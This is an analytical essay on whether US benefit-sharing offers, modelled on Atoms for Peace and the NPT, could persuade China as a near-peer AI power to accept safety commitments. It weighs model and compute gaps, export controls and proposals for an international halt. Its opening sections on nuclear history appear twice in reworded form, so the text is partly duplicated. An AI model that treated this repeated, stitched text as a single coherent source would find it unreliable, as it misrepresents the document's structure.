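# Do benefit-sharing offers appeal to China as a near-peer AI power?

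## What are benefit-sharing offers, and for whom were they designed?

Benefit sharing means giving other countries more access to the gains from a technology that a few countries control. In AI policy, the term covers cheap access to models, as well as computing power, technical training and money. Researchers often propose it as part of a trade in which a country that accepts rules on dangerous AI gets help using safe AI. It stops short of power sharing, in which the giver hands over technology, security or decision rights that change the balance of power between the two sides.

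Benefit-sharing offers have their origin in nuclear policy. In 1953 the United States launched Atoms for Peace, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections and pledges of peaceful use. Several AI proposals are openly modelled on it. The programme served countries that wanted reactors but could not easily build them alone. China already builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, so a direct copy of the nuclear offer may contain little that China cannot produce itself.

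### The nuclear bargain

The United States first tried secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 closed off its whole nuclear programme and in effect banned nuclear exports. That year the United States also proposed a plan to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy, under which it would keep its own bombs until inspections worked. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as a way of making the American lead permanent. The Arms Control Association's history *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* attributes the later shift away from secrecy to Soviet progress. By 1953 the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device and would soon be able to offer other countries peaceful nuclear help. American officials feared a propaganda defeat in the developing world if the United States had nothing to offer.

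The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also cites commercial competition from Canada and Britain as a motive. It quotes a later national security memorandum on the programme's premise, that the United States had "more to gain than lose" by associating itself with the peaceful nuclear ambitions of "friendly foreign countries".

In *Atoms for Peace*, an address to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the governments "principally involved" contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and other peaceful work, with the special purpose of supplying electricity to "the power-starved areas of the world".

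Eisenhower named the Soviet Union as one of the governments principally involved, so the plan expected it to contribute nuclear material, not to receive reactors. The plan offered Moscow a founder's place in the new agency, a channel for private talks, and a first small reduction in the material available for bombs on both sides. Eisenhower also saw it as an advantage that the powers could start without first agreeing on a complete system of worldwide inspection, the issue on which the 1946 plan had failed.

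The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took three years to arrange. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, a legal study from the time, counted eighty-two states at the conference that settled its statute and seventy signatures on 26 October 1956. They thought the agency unusual among international organisations because it combined two functions. Under the statute, the IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy, with "due consideration for the needs of the under-developed areas", and runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone has diverted material to military use.

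In that first design, safeguards covered whatever the agency supplied or supervised, and anything else only if the states concerned asked for it. A country that accepted no aid therefore did not have to accept inspections. The statute also reserves seats on the governing board for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, which gives them a benefit separate from the aid itself, a say over its terms.

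The exchange became a general rule with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature on 1 July 1968. In the text, which UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* reproduces, four articles carry the bargain:

- Article I: states with nuclear weapons undertake not to transfer them, and not to help anyone else acquire them.
- Article II: states without nuclear weapons undertake not to make or acquire any.
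- Article III: the states without weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all fissionable material in all their peaceful nuclear activities, whether or not it came from abroad.
- Article IV: every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and may take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Parties able to help others should do so, especially in states without weapons, and with developing areas in mind.

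Article VI adds a promise by all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had done so in 1964, which makes it one of the five recognised nuclear powers, along with the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain and France. As a party, it does not have to renounce nuclear weapons under Article II or accept inspections under Article III. The best-known benefits-for-restraint deal thus required China not to spread nuclear weapons and to negotiate on disarmament, but let it keep its arsenal. This makes the treaty a weak precedent for offering China benefits in exchange for restraint in AI, because the treaty placed China among the states offering the benefits.

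### Who took the offer

GAO's *Foreign Nuclear Energy Programs* (1975), an audit for the US Congress, reports that the programme gave 26 countries about $9 million in grants for research reactors from 1953 to 1962. Each grant covered up to half the reactor's cost, to a maximum of $350,000. Nineteen countries also received $2.7 million for research equipment. The US Export-Import Bank authorised much more in loans, about $2.14 billion for nuclear projects abroad between 1958 and 1974, nearly all of it to build or fuel 42 power projects.

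The 26 included Pakistan, Indonesia, Thailand and Colombia, but also West Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which were hardly power-starved, so poverty was evidently not a requirement. All 26 had signed cooperation agreements with the United States, and none had nuclear weapons. Taiwan was among them, but the People's Republic of China was not.

Congress revised the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to allow nuclear exports to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. The rules "ordinarily" also required recipients to send used fuel to American plants for processing, keep records of their nuclear material and eventually accept IAEA safeguards. According to the Arms Control Association, American enforcement was not very strict, other suppliers required less, and the IAEA's safeguards were looser than planned.

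India shows what a capable and determined recipient could do with this assistance. It already had a nuclear programme, led by the ambitious Homi Bhabha. In February 1955 the United States sold it ten tons of heavy water for the Cirus research reactor, four years before the reactor was complete, and over the following two decades lent or gave it more than $93 million. When Washington offered the standard research-reactor deal in May 1955, Bhabha turned it down and asked for a power reactor without the essential safeguards, which he called "onerous" and "more or less of an insult". The United States refused to drop the safeguards but kept supplying India, and the technology and materials Bhabha had gathered enabled the country to explode a nuclear device in 1974.

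Israel and Pakistan also diverted American help to military uses, and South Africa got past the controls as well. These were the countries that most wanted a bomb, or the means to make one, and they used civilian help to supplement a weapons option rather than replace it.

On the other side, the non-proliferation system caught and defeated attempts at diversion in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. The Arms Control Association counts the agency, the safeguards and the norm against spreading the bomb among the programme's lasting results. I give this weight because fewer than ten states still have nuclear weapons. But it supports the value of the inspections and the norm that came with the reactors more strongly than the idea that reactors by themselves persuaded anyone to give up a weapon.

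## What are benefit-sharing offers, and for whom were they designed?

Benefit sharing means giving other countries more access to the gains from a technology that a few countries control. In AI policy, the term covers computing power, technical training, money and cheap access to models. Researchers often propose it as part of a trade in which a country that accepts rules on dangerous AI gets help using safe AI. It stops short of power-sharing, in which the giver hands over technology, security or decision rights that change the balance of power between the two sides.

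The idea of offering a technology's benefits in exchange for commitments comes from nuclear policy. In 1953 the United States announced Atoms for Peace, a programme to offer other countries civilian nuclear technology, and it came to ask for pledges of peaceful use and inspections in return. Several AI proposals openly copy this programme. The countries it served usually wanted a reactor and could not easily build one alone. China already builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, so an AI offer copied directly from Atoms for Peace may contain little that China cannot build itself.

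### The nuclear bargain

The United States first tried secrecy, closing off its whole nuclear programme and in effect banning nuclear exports with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. That year it also proposed to the United Nations a plan for international control of atomic energy, under which it would keep its own bombs until inspections worked. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to freeze the American lead. *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, a history from the Arms Control Association, attributes the later shift away from secrecy to Soviet progress. By 1953 the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device and would soon be able to offer other countries peaceful nuclear help. American officials feared a propaganda defeat in the developing world if they had nothing to offer themselves.

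The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also cites commercial competition from Canada and Britain as a motive. It quotes a later national security memorandum, according to which the programme was based on the premise that the United States had "more to gain than lose" by associating itself with the peaceful nuclear ambitions of "friendly foreign countries".

In *Atoms for Peace*, delivered to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the governments "principally involved" contribute uranium and fissionable material from their own stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and other peaceful work, with the special purpose of supplying electricity to "the power-starved areas of the world".

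Eisenhower named the Soviet Union as one of the governments principally involved, so the rival superpower was to contribute nuclear material, and the plan offered it no reactors. Moscow stood to gain a founder's place in the new agency, a channel for private talks, and a first small cut in the material available for bombs on both sides. Eisenhower also saw it as an advantage that the powers could start without first agreeing on a complete system of worldwide inspection, an issue that had helped defeat the 1946 plan.

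The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took almost three years to arrange. *Atoms for Peace*, a legal study from the time, counted eighty-two states at the conference that settled the agency's statute and seventy signatures on 26 October 1956 (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957). Bechhoefer and Stein thought the agency unique among international organisations, partly because it combined two functions. Under its statute, it promotes civilian nuclear energy "with due consideration for the needs of the under-developed areas", and it runs safeguards, the checks that nobody has diverted material to military use.

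In that first design, safeguards covered whatever the agency supplied or supervised, and anything else only if the states concerned asked for it. A country that took no help did not have to accept inspections. The most advanced states gained a say over the terms on which others received help, because the statute reserves seats on the governing board for the ten members furthest ahead in nuclear technology.

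The exchange became a general rule with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1 July 1968. In UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text as the UN disarmament office publishes it, four articles carry the bargain:

- Article I: states with nuclear weapons undertake not to transfer them, and not to help states without them to get any.
- Article II: states without nuclear weapons undertake not to make or acquire any.
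- Article III: the states without weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all fissionable material in all their peaceful nuclear activities, and no longer only on what the agency supplied.
- Article IV: every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and may take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Parties able to help others should do so, especially in states without weapons, and with developing areas in mind.

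Article VI adds a promise by all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

A country's obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty depend on whether it is a nuclear-weapon state, which Article IX defines as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China did so in 1964, so it is one of the five recognised nuclear powers, along with the United States, Russia, Britain and France. It must not spread nuclear weapons and must pursue talks on disarmament, but Article II doesn't require it to give up its arsenal and Article III doesn't require it to accept inspections. The treaty is an odd precedent for offering China benefits in return for restraint in AI, because under the treaty China is one of the states that provide benefits in return for other countries' restraint.

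### Who took the offer

GAO's *Foreign Nuclear Energy Programs* (1975), an audit for the US Congress, reports that up to 1962 the programme gave 26 countries about $9 million in grants for research reactors, each capped at $350,000 or half the cost of the reactor, whichever was lower. Nineteen countries also received $2.7 million for research equipment. The US Export-Import Bank authorised far more in loans, about $2.14 billion between 1958 and 1974 for nuclear projects abroad, nearly all of it to build or fuel 42 power projects.

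The 26 included Pakistan, Indonesia, Thailand and Colombia, but also West Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which were not short of electricity by the standards of the day, so poverty was evidently not the criterion. None of the 26 had nuclear weapons, and the list included Taiwan but not mainland China.

Congress revised the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to allow nuclear exports to countries that committed not to use them for weapons. The rules also "ordinarily" required recipients to send used fuel to American plants for processing, keep records of their nuclear material and eventually accept IAEA safeguards. But according to the Arms Control Association, American enforcement was not very strict, other suppliers required less, and the IAEA's safeguards were looser than planned.

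India shows what a capable and determined recipient could do with nuclear assistance. It already had strong demand for nuclear technology and an energetic nuclear chief, Homi Bhabha. The United States sold it ten tons of heavy water for the Cirus research reactor in February 1955, four years before the reactor was finished, and lent or gave it more than $93 million between 1954 and 1974. When Washington offered the standard research-reactor deal in May 1955, Bhabha turned it down and asked for a power reactor without the essential safeguards, which he called "onerous" and "more or less of an insult". The United States insisted on safeguards for any such sale but kept supplying India, and the technology and materials Bhabha had gathered enabled the country to explode a nuclear device in 1974.

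Israel and Pakistan also diverted American help to military uses, and South Africa exploited the same gaps. Governments that wanted a weapons option badly enough accepted civilian help without giving up that option.

On the other side, the new safeguards and norms exposed and stopped diversion in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea, and the Arms Control Association counts the agency and the norm against spreading the bomb among the programme's lasting results. This evidence deserves weight, given that fewer than ten states have nuclear weapons today. But it supports the inspections that came with the reactors, and gives much weaker support to the idea that supplying reactors was enough to dissuade any state from building a bomb.

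States that already had nuclear weapons kept building more. The American stockpile grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000 during Eisenhower's eight years in office. France first tested a nuclear weapon in 1960, and China did so in 1964. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, a commentary on US–China AI policy, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries while signing arms control agreements with each other to limit their own forces.

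### How AI proposals took the idea over

The scarce material in AI is compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, compares its role to that of enriched uranium in nuclear policy. The United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, by O'Keefe's count, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. These countries can therefore decide who gets the hardware. They do so through export controls, which forbid the sale of chips, chipmaking equipment or other technology abroad, or require a licence for it.

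O'Keefe builds a package of three commitments on that position. Member states would hold frontier AI systems in their territory to common safety standards. Those that gain most from AI would pay for programmes that spread the gains, "especially to member states in the Global South". Members would also act together to keep high-risk systems from non-members, with export controls as a main tool. The benefits are meant to compensate states for the burden of the rules, and the controls are meant to stop outsiders from undercutting both. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of access to frontier hardware and software.

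Recipients could choose from subsidised model access, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe sees a danger that the nuclear planners underrated. A state might collect chips and model weights (the trained parameters that make a model work), then leave the agreement and keep them. This is a reason to favour benefits that the giver can switch off if a state leaves.

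Chips for Peace may have to make better offers than China, a rival donor whose technological aid comes with fewer conditions. If China succeeds in building an independent chip industry, O'Keefe writes, the scheme "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted". He does not explain what would make China want to join, and the menu of benefits does not answer that question because it is designed for countries that lack frontier AI.

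American policy has sorted countries in a similar way. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025 divided the world into three groups, ranging from close allies, which faced almost no restrictions, to countries under an arms embargo, including China. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May before it took effect, but the practice of courting the countries in between has continued. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia together with stronger enforcement of export controls.

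The fullest account of what countries could share is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. It identifies three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. The first is growth and development in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical and includes the safety bargain. A state may share to win support for safety standards, give others less reason to race, strengthen common defences, or gain partners and markets.

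The methods correspond to stages in the making of AI:

| What the giver shares | Examples in Dennis and colleagues | A difficulty they raise |
|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Pooled compute on the model of the CERN physics laboratory, cloud subsidies, training for engineers, open datasets | One resource is worth little without the others |
| Access to finished models | Subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries, open models that anyone can download | Wider access also helps people who want to misuse the models |
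| Financial proceeds | A pledge by AI companies to give away windfall profits, larger aid budgets, a global fund | Companies and voters may refuse to pay |

The worked examples show that the offers were designed with poorer countries in mind. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet access, and without it neither a subscription nor a cloud subsidy is of much use. These are real obstacles for Ethiopia, but they are not what keeps China from getting what it wants.

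Dennis and colleagues list five challenges that face every method of benefit-sharing. Sharing may be redundant, because markets are already spreading AI. It may be intractable, because governments and firms would have to act against their own incentives, and the record on such promises is poor: only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target in 2023. It may raise risks by giving AI to people who misuse it or by adding competitors who cut corners on safety. It may conflict with other strategic goals, making states least willing to share when AI matters most. And it may become a means of coercion, if the giver waits until the recipient depends on a model and then threatens to withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues raise this last concern on behalf of low- and middle-income countries, but a strong state that expects hostility from the giver has at least as much reason to worry about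 it.

The same report counts China with the United States as a "frontier AI state", which makes it a provider of benefits rather than a recipient, and cites China's own pledges of AI help to developing countries. The report discusses sharing with a competitor in one short passage. If the United States gained an "extremely dominant position" in AI, it might offer rivals limited and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. Such an offer assumes that the rivals are far behind. The report warns that when a rival is close, some models of competition suggest that sharing technology can narrow the gap and give the country behind more reason to race.

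China already receives shared benefits in at least one case. The United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. Debris from a collision could hit any country's satellites, so the United States benefits from sharing the data whether or not the two countries trust each other. The example is modest and has little in common with a subsidy.

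*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals that researchers had made since 2023. Most would regulate any model whose training takes more than a set amount of compute, but the suggested thresholds vary ten-thousandfold, from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The review's own proposed treaty would leave the checking to AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The institutes could have a model's development paused if they judged the risk unacceptable.

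The proposals repeatedly offer a joint international laboratory, benefit sharing, and trade as incentives to sign. Scholefield and colleagues think benefit sharing and trade are the most promising. They expect benefit sharing to attract "states not at the forefront of AI development". For states at the forefront, they see a possible appeal in a larger world market, which is a reason to give benefits rather than receive them. Under the trade incentive, states that meet the standards would restrict commerce in AI products with states that do not. If the United States and China both joined such a scheme, everyone else would have a strong reason to follow. Scholefield and colleagues also think their treaty can work only if both the United States and China join, but the benefits they describe are for other countries.

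## What would make an offer worth accepting for a country that builds frontier AI itself?

A benefit is worth only what it adds to what a country would have anyway. China can already train strong models, so access to American ones adds less there than it would in Ethiopia. The benefit shrinks further if China expects Washington to cut it off, or if relying on it would weaken China's own industry. An offer is attractive when what remains is more than the cost of the commitment that comes with it:

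p(B − A) − D > C

- B is the value of the benefit while the supply lasts.
- A is the value of what the country can get without the deal, by making it, buying it elsewhere or smuggling it.
- p is the chance that the supply lasts.
- D is the cost of becoming dependent, such as a neglected domestic industry or the leverage that the giver gains.
- C is the cost of the commitment that the giver asks for.

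The country gains B − A if the supply lasts and nothing if the supply stops, because it then falls back on A. The expected gain is therefore p(B − A). A country that has let its own industry run down will fall back on something worse than A, and D covers that loss. The test also assumes that the country bears the full burden of its commitment even if deliveries stop. That burden would be smaller if China could drop its promise once the chips stopped coming.

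The numbers below are invented, and only show how the test works.

| | State with little AI | Near-peer |
|---|---|---|
| B, value of the benefit | 100 | 100 |
| A, what it can get without the deal | 10 | 80 |
| p, chance that supply lasts | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| D, cost of dependence | 5 | 20 |
| p(B − A) | 72 | 10 |
| Gain before paying C | 67 | −10 |

The state with little AI should accept the benefit if it would lose less than 67 from the commitment required in return. The near-peer loses 10 from the benefit alone, so it should decline even if no commitment is required.

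A more reliable supply would not by itself make the offer worth accepting. Even with p at 0.9, the near-peer loses 2, because it has only 20 to gain. If the cost of dependence also falls to 5, the near-peer gains 13 overall.

The giver can also make the offer more attractive by lowering A, what the near-peer could get without the deal. If A were only 40, the original offer would be worth 10 to the near-peer instead of −10. Export controls followed by an offer to relax them work roughly like this. But a country that has just lost its supply has good reason to expect to lose it again, which lowers p. If the controls push A down to 60 and p down to 0.3, the near-peer still loses 8 by accepting.

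A also differs from one benefit to another. China's position in models is much stronger than its position in chips.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from two months to eight or more, partly because the methods differ. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index and measures how long Chinese models take to reach American scores. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, ran a suite of benchmarks on one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reports the lowest estimates in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). They come from Bloomberg Intelligence, Stanford's AI Index and Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University. Huxiu, a Chinese technology news site, reports the most recent figures, from the testing firm Artificial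 Analysis, in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

| Estimate | Period | Gap | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Time lag on a combined index |
| Stanford, in China Daily | March 2026 | 2.7% | Best American model against best Chinese model |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months | Government tests of one Chinese model |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | After DeepSeek's September 2026 release | About 3% | Performance of top models |
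| Zhang, in China Daily | Reported October 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Expert judgement |
| Artificial Analysis, in Huxiu | 8 December 2026 | 18 points (47 against 65) | Index with heavy weight on agent tasks |

The percentages are the hardest to interpret because they depend on the scale of the test. Artificial Analysis's 18-point gap is 28 percent of the top score, about nine times Bloomberg's figure from the autumn. The difference is partly due to the strong models American companies released in the two or three months between the figures. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by seven points while the best Chinese score rose by one. The index also changed. Its newest version gives 60 percent of the weight to unpublished questions, which developers cannot train for, and 55 percent to complex agent tasks. Chinese models do worse on these, so part of the widening from four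 points in January reflects a harder test.

The length of a lag in months depends on how an analyst counts it, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one. An analyst can count from the American model just below it, count from the one just above it, or fit smooth lines through both countries' scores. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3 on Epoch's index. Google had reached 144.0 in late March and OpenAI 146.8 in mid-April, so the lag was about six months counting from Google's model and about five counting from OpenAI's.

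The uncertainty in the scores matters more than the choice between the two. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so that range covers almost a year of progress. For 2026, it puts the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, four months and eight points behind the best closed ones, though at that rate eight points would take about seven months. Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the gap for most of 2026, with a wider gap by December.

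How much that lag hurts China depends on the use. For everyday work, a model from half a year ago does most of what the newest one does. Developers who can choose freely often choose Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, was the most used model on the platform OpenRouter in the 30 days to early October, according to China Daily. China also does not depend on one company. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. For ordinary model access, then, A is close to B.

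There are two reasons not to place China any closer to the frontier. First, Chinese models have lost much of their price advantage. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 at about $1 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scores 42 at about $5. Second, the gap is wider in some of the areas governments care about most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, performed significantly below the newest frontier models with strong cyber skills.

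A lead of a few months may also come to matter more, because a small lead can grow if AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. According to Huxiu, the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own model, Claude, rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) puts the possibility of a growing lead at the centre of the American debate over technology controls.

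### How much compute does China have?

China is much further behind in compute. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. This comparison exaggerates the national gap because DeepSeek is small compared with Alibaba or ByteDance, but large Chinese companies also spend less than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

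Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall with chips that American rules forbid them to buy. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Even that much seems to fall well short of demand, since banned B300 servers sell there for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). Part of the premium pays smugglers for their risk, but it's still the nearest thing to a market price for B − A. Buyers would not pay it if a Chinese chip did the same job for less.

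Chinese experts openly acknowledge the weakness in domestic chips. In China Daily, the Tsinghua computer scientist Tang Jie says that China still has to catch up in high-end computing chips. Yu Xiaohui, former president of a Chinese government research academy, says that China has built a lot of computing capacity but that its domestic chips often run on different software systems. Developers therefore lose time adapting their models to each kind. These remarks are about quality and don't show how many usable chips China's factories can produce.

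More money would not quickly solve China's chip manufacturing problem. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that the best chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. China would need equivalents of both the chips and the equipment.

China's supply of computing power from abroad was shrinking by late 2026. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, and in November the US government introduced a rule to restrict this. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia also set its cloud partners a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese customers. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects that to become at least 12 months if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation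 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Meanwhile, American companies were blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5.5 among the delayed models. Chinese developers had long relied on both methods, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

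China's strength in models therefore rests partly on American inputs. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate homegrown capabilities, which come from domestic compute, talent and data, from those derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other means. They use the distinction to consider whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down. It also matters for the value of an offer, because Washington can reduce the part of A that comes from American technology but has much less influence over the homegrown part. If the November measures hold, A will fall for models too, and an offer of chips or model access will be worth more in 2027 than it was in mid-2026.

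Whether they will hold is uncertain. Rhodium Group describes American policy as standing between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, with a middle path most likely. This uncertainty keeps p low for Beijing, because if Washington can reverse its policy to grant access, it can also reverse it to withdraw access. Chinese planners have a precedent in the Soviet Union's withdrawal of nuclear aid to China in 1959 and 1960. They also seem to consider D high, judging by their reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington had cleared them for sale.

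### Benefit sharing and power-sharing

The distinction between benefit sharing and power-sharing helps explain why ordinary offers do so little for a near-peer. Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* counts benefits as power-sharing when they significantly change the balance of power. Its examples are the weights of a frontier model, offensive military technology, and a veto over key decisions on developing and deploying frontier AI.

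Justen sorts the possible benefits into four groups: money and resources, access to frontier AI, help with national security, and "seats at the table" where countries make decisions about AI. Most of these benefits are designed to leave the American lead intact. The United States could share models limited to a single field, such as healthcare, or general models one to three generations old. It could monitor their use, slow them down, or cut them off at any time.

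These precautions make sense for the giver, but they remove most of what a near-peer would want. Zhang estimates that China lags by two to three months, which Zhang equates to about one model generation. If that is right, a model one generation old gives China nothing new, and B − A is zero. If the lag is eight months, as CAISI estimates, a recent model would have some value, but China would still get monitored access to something it expects to match within the year.

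The ability to cut off access, which O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal favours, protects the giver but also lowers p for the recipient. Justen notes that revocable benefits need more credibility, because the recipient has to trust that they will continue. Access to a model over the internet can end in a minute, while cash is hard to take back.

Justen's main argument for power-sharing is about a large concession the United States might want from China, which is to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China would give up its best chance of matching American power in return for benefits from a country whose power was still growing. It might fear that the United States would break the deal, keep control of the technology and "leave China with little to show for its costly commitment". In a tense period, Justen adds, China might even see reason to attack American data centres before the United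 States gained a decisive advantage.

Power-sharing helps an offer meet the test in two ways. China cannot create a veto over American AI development on its own, however good its engineers are, so A is zero. Power the recipient holds directly is also hard to withdraw. If China had a copy of a model's weights on its own computers, Washington could not cancel its access, so p would be close to 1.

Justen calls the distinction fuzzy, since a very large and irrevocable payment also starts to shift power. It is even fuzzier when the recipient is a near-peer. Ten thousand advanced chips would help Kenya's universities and hospitals without changing Kenya's power relative to the United States. In China, they could go to a laboratory that is short of compute and competes directly with American ones. The scarcity that makes chips valuable to China is also why Washington restricts them, so any offer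 large enough to interest Beijing is likely to worry the Americans who have to approve it.

Justen acknowledges a weak point in the argument. A state that breaks its word normally risks sanctions, a damaged reputation or the loss of assets held by a third party, but very advanced AI might make its owner strong enough to ignore all of these. If China believed that the United States would soon be that strong, it might refuse even a deal whose terms it liked. Justen does not solve this problem, but suggests moving in small, reversible steps. China could halt its most advanced work without dismantling its programme, and restart if the United States broke the agreement. This approach lowers C and would suit a country that estimates p at one half.

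Paying for restraint can also backfire. If states expect the United States to pay them to slow down, they have a reason to speed up first so that they have a bigger slowdown to sell.

### From a hotline to a halt

Everything so far concerns the left side of the test. C varies even more, because "AI safety commitments" can mean almost anything.

| Commitment | What China would give up |
|---|---|
| A hotline for AI incidents | Officials' time, and some embarrassment when something goes wrong |
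| Exchange of safety-testing methods | Some information about what its laboratories know |
| Outside tests before release | Speed, and secrecy about its models' weaknesses |
| Inspection of large training runs | Secrecy about its data centres and chip stock |
| A halt in frontier development | Its chance to catch up with or overtake the United States |

A near-peer could agree to a hotline for almost nothing in return. For a halt, no plausible amount of model access would be enough.

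The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, possibly for decades, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>.

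Both limits are far below the computation Chinese companies already use to train models. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, four times the proposed maximum. Epoch AI's rough estimate for Qwen3-Max is 15 times the maximum. China could keep using these models but could not train their successors on the same scale.

It also could not compensate with more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A cap on computation alone would therefore weaken over time, so the draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.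 Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and could respond to violations with sanctions or, ultimately, by disrupting a dangerous project.

In return, China and the United States would be the first two members of an executive council that governs the system by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. The draft offers China this veto and an American halt, while benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure are meant to bring in other countries. By Justen's definition, the offer to China is power-sharing, and the MIRI researchers list the loss of the American technological lead among the plan's drawbacks.

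An American halt could be worth a great deal to a country that is behind and short of chips, and China can't impose one by itself. Inspections would replace some of the missing trust, which raises p. But the bargain is less equal than the council suggests, because existing models would remain in use and the United States would keep the better ones, along with most of the computers to run them. A freeze would look good to Beijing if it expected to fall further behind, but if it expected to catch up, it would see the freeze as giving up the lead it hoped to win and accepting second place permanently.

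### Would shared fear make payment unnecessary?

States also limit dangerous technologies out of fear. If Chinese leaders thought that a frontier model might escape human control, they would want safeguards for China's own sake, whether or not the United States offered anything in return. Scher and colleagues argue along these lines that leaders who understood the risk would find the political will for a halt, since even a 10 percent chance of extinction is far above the risk governments accept from nuclear power.

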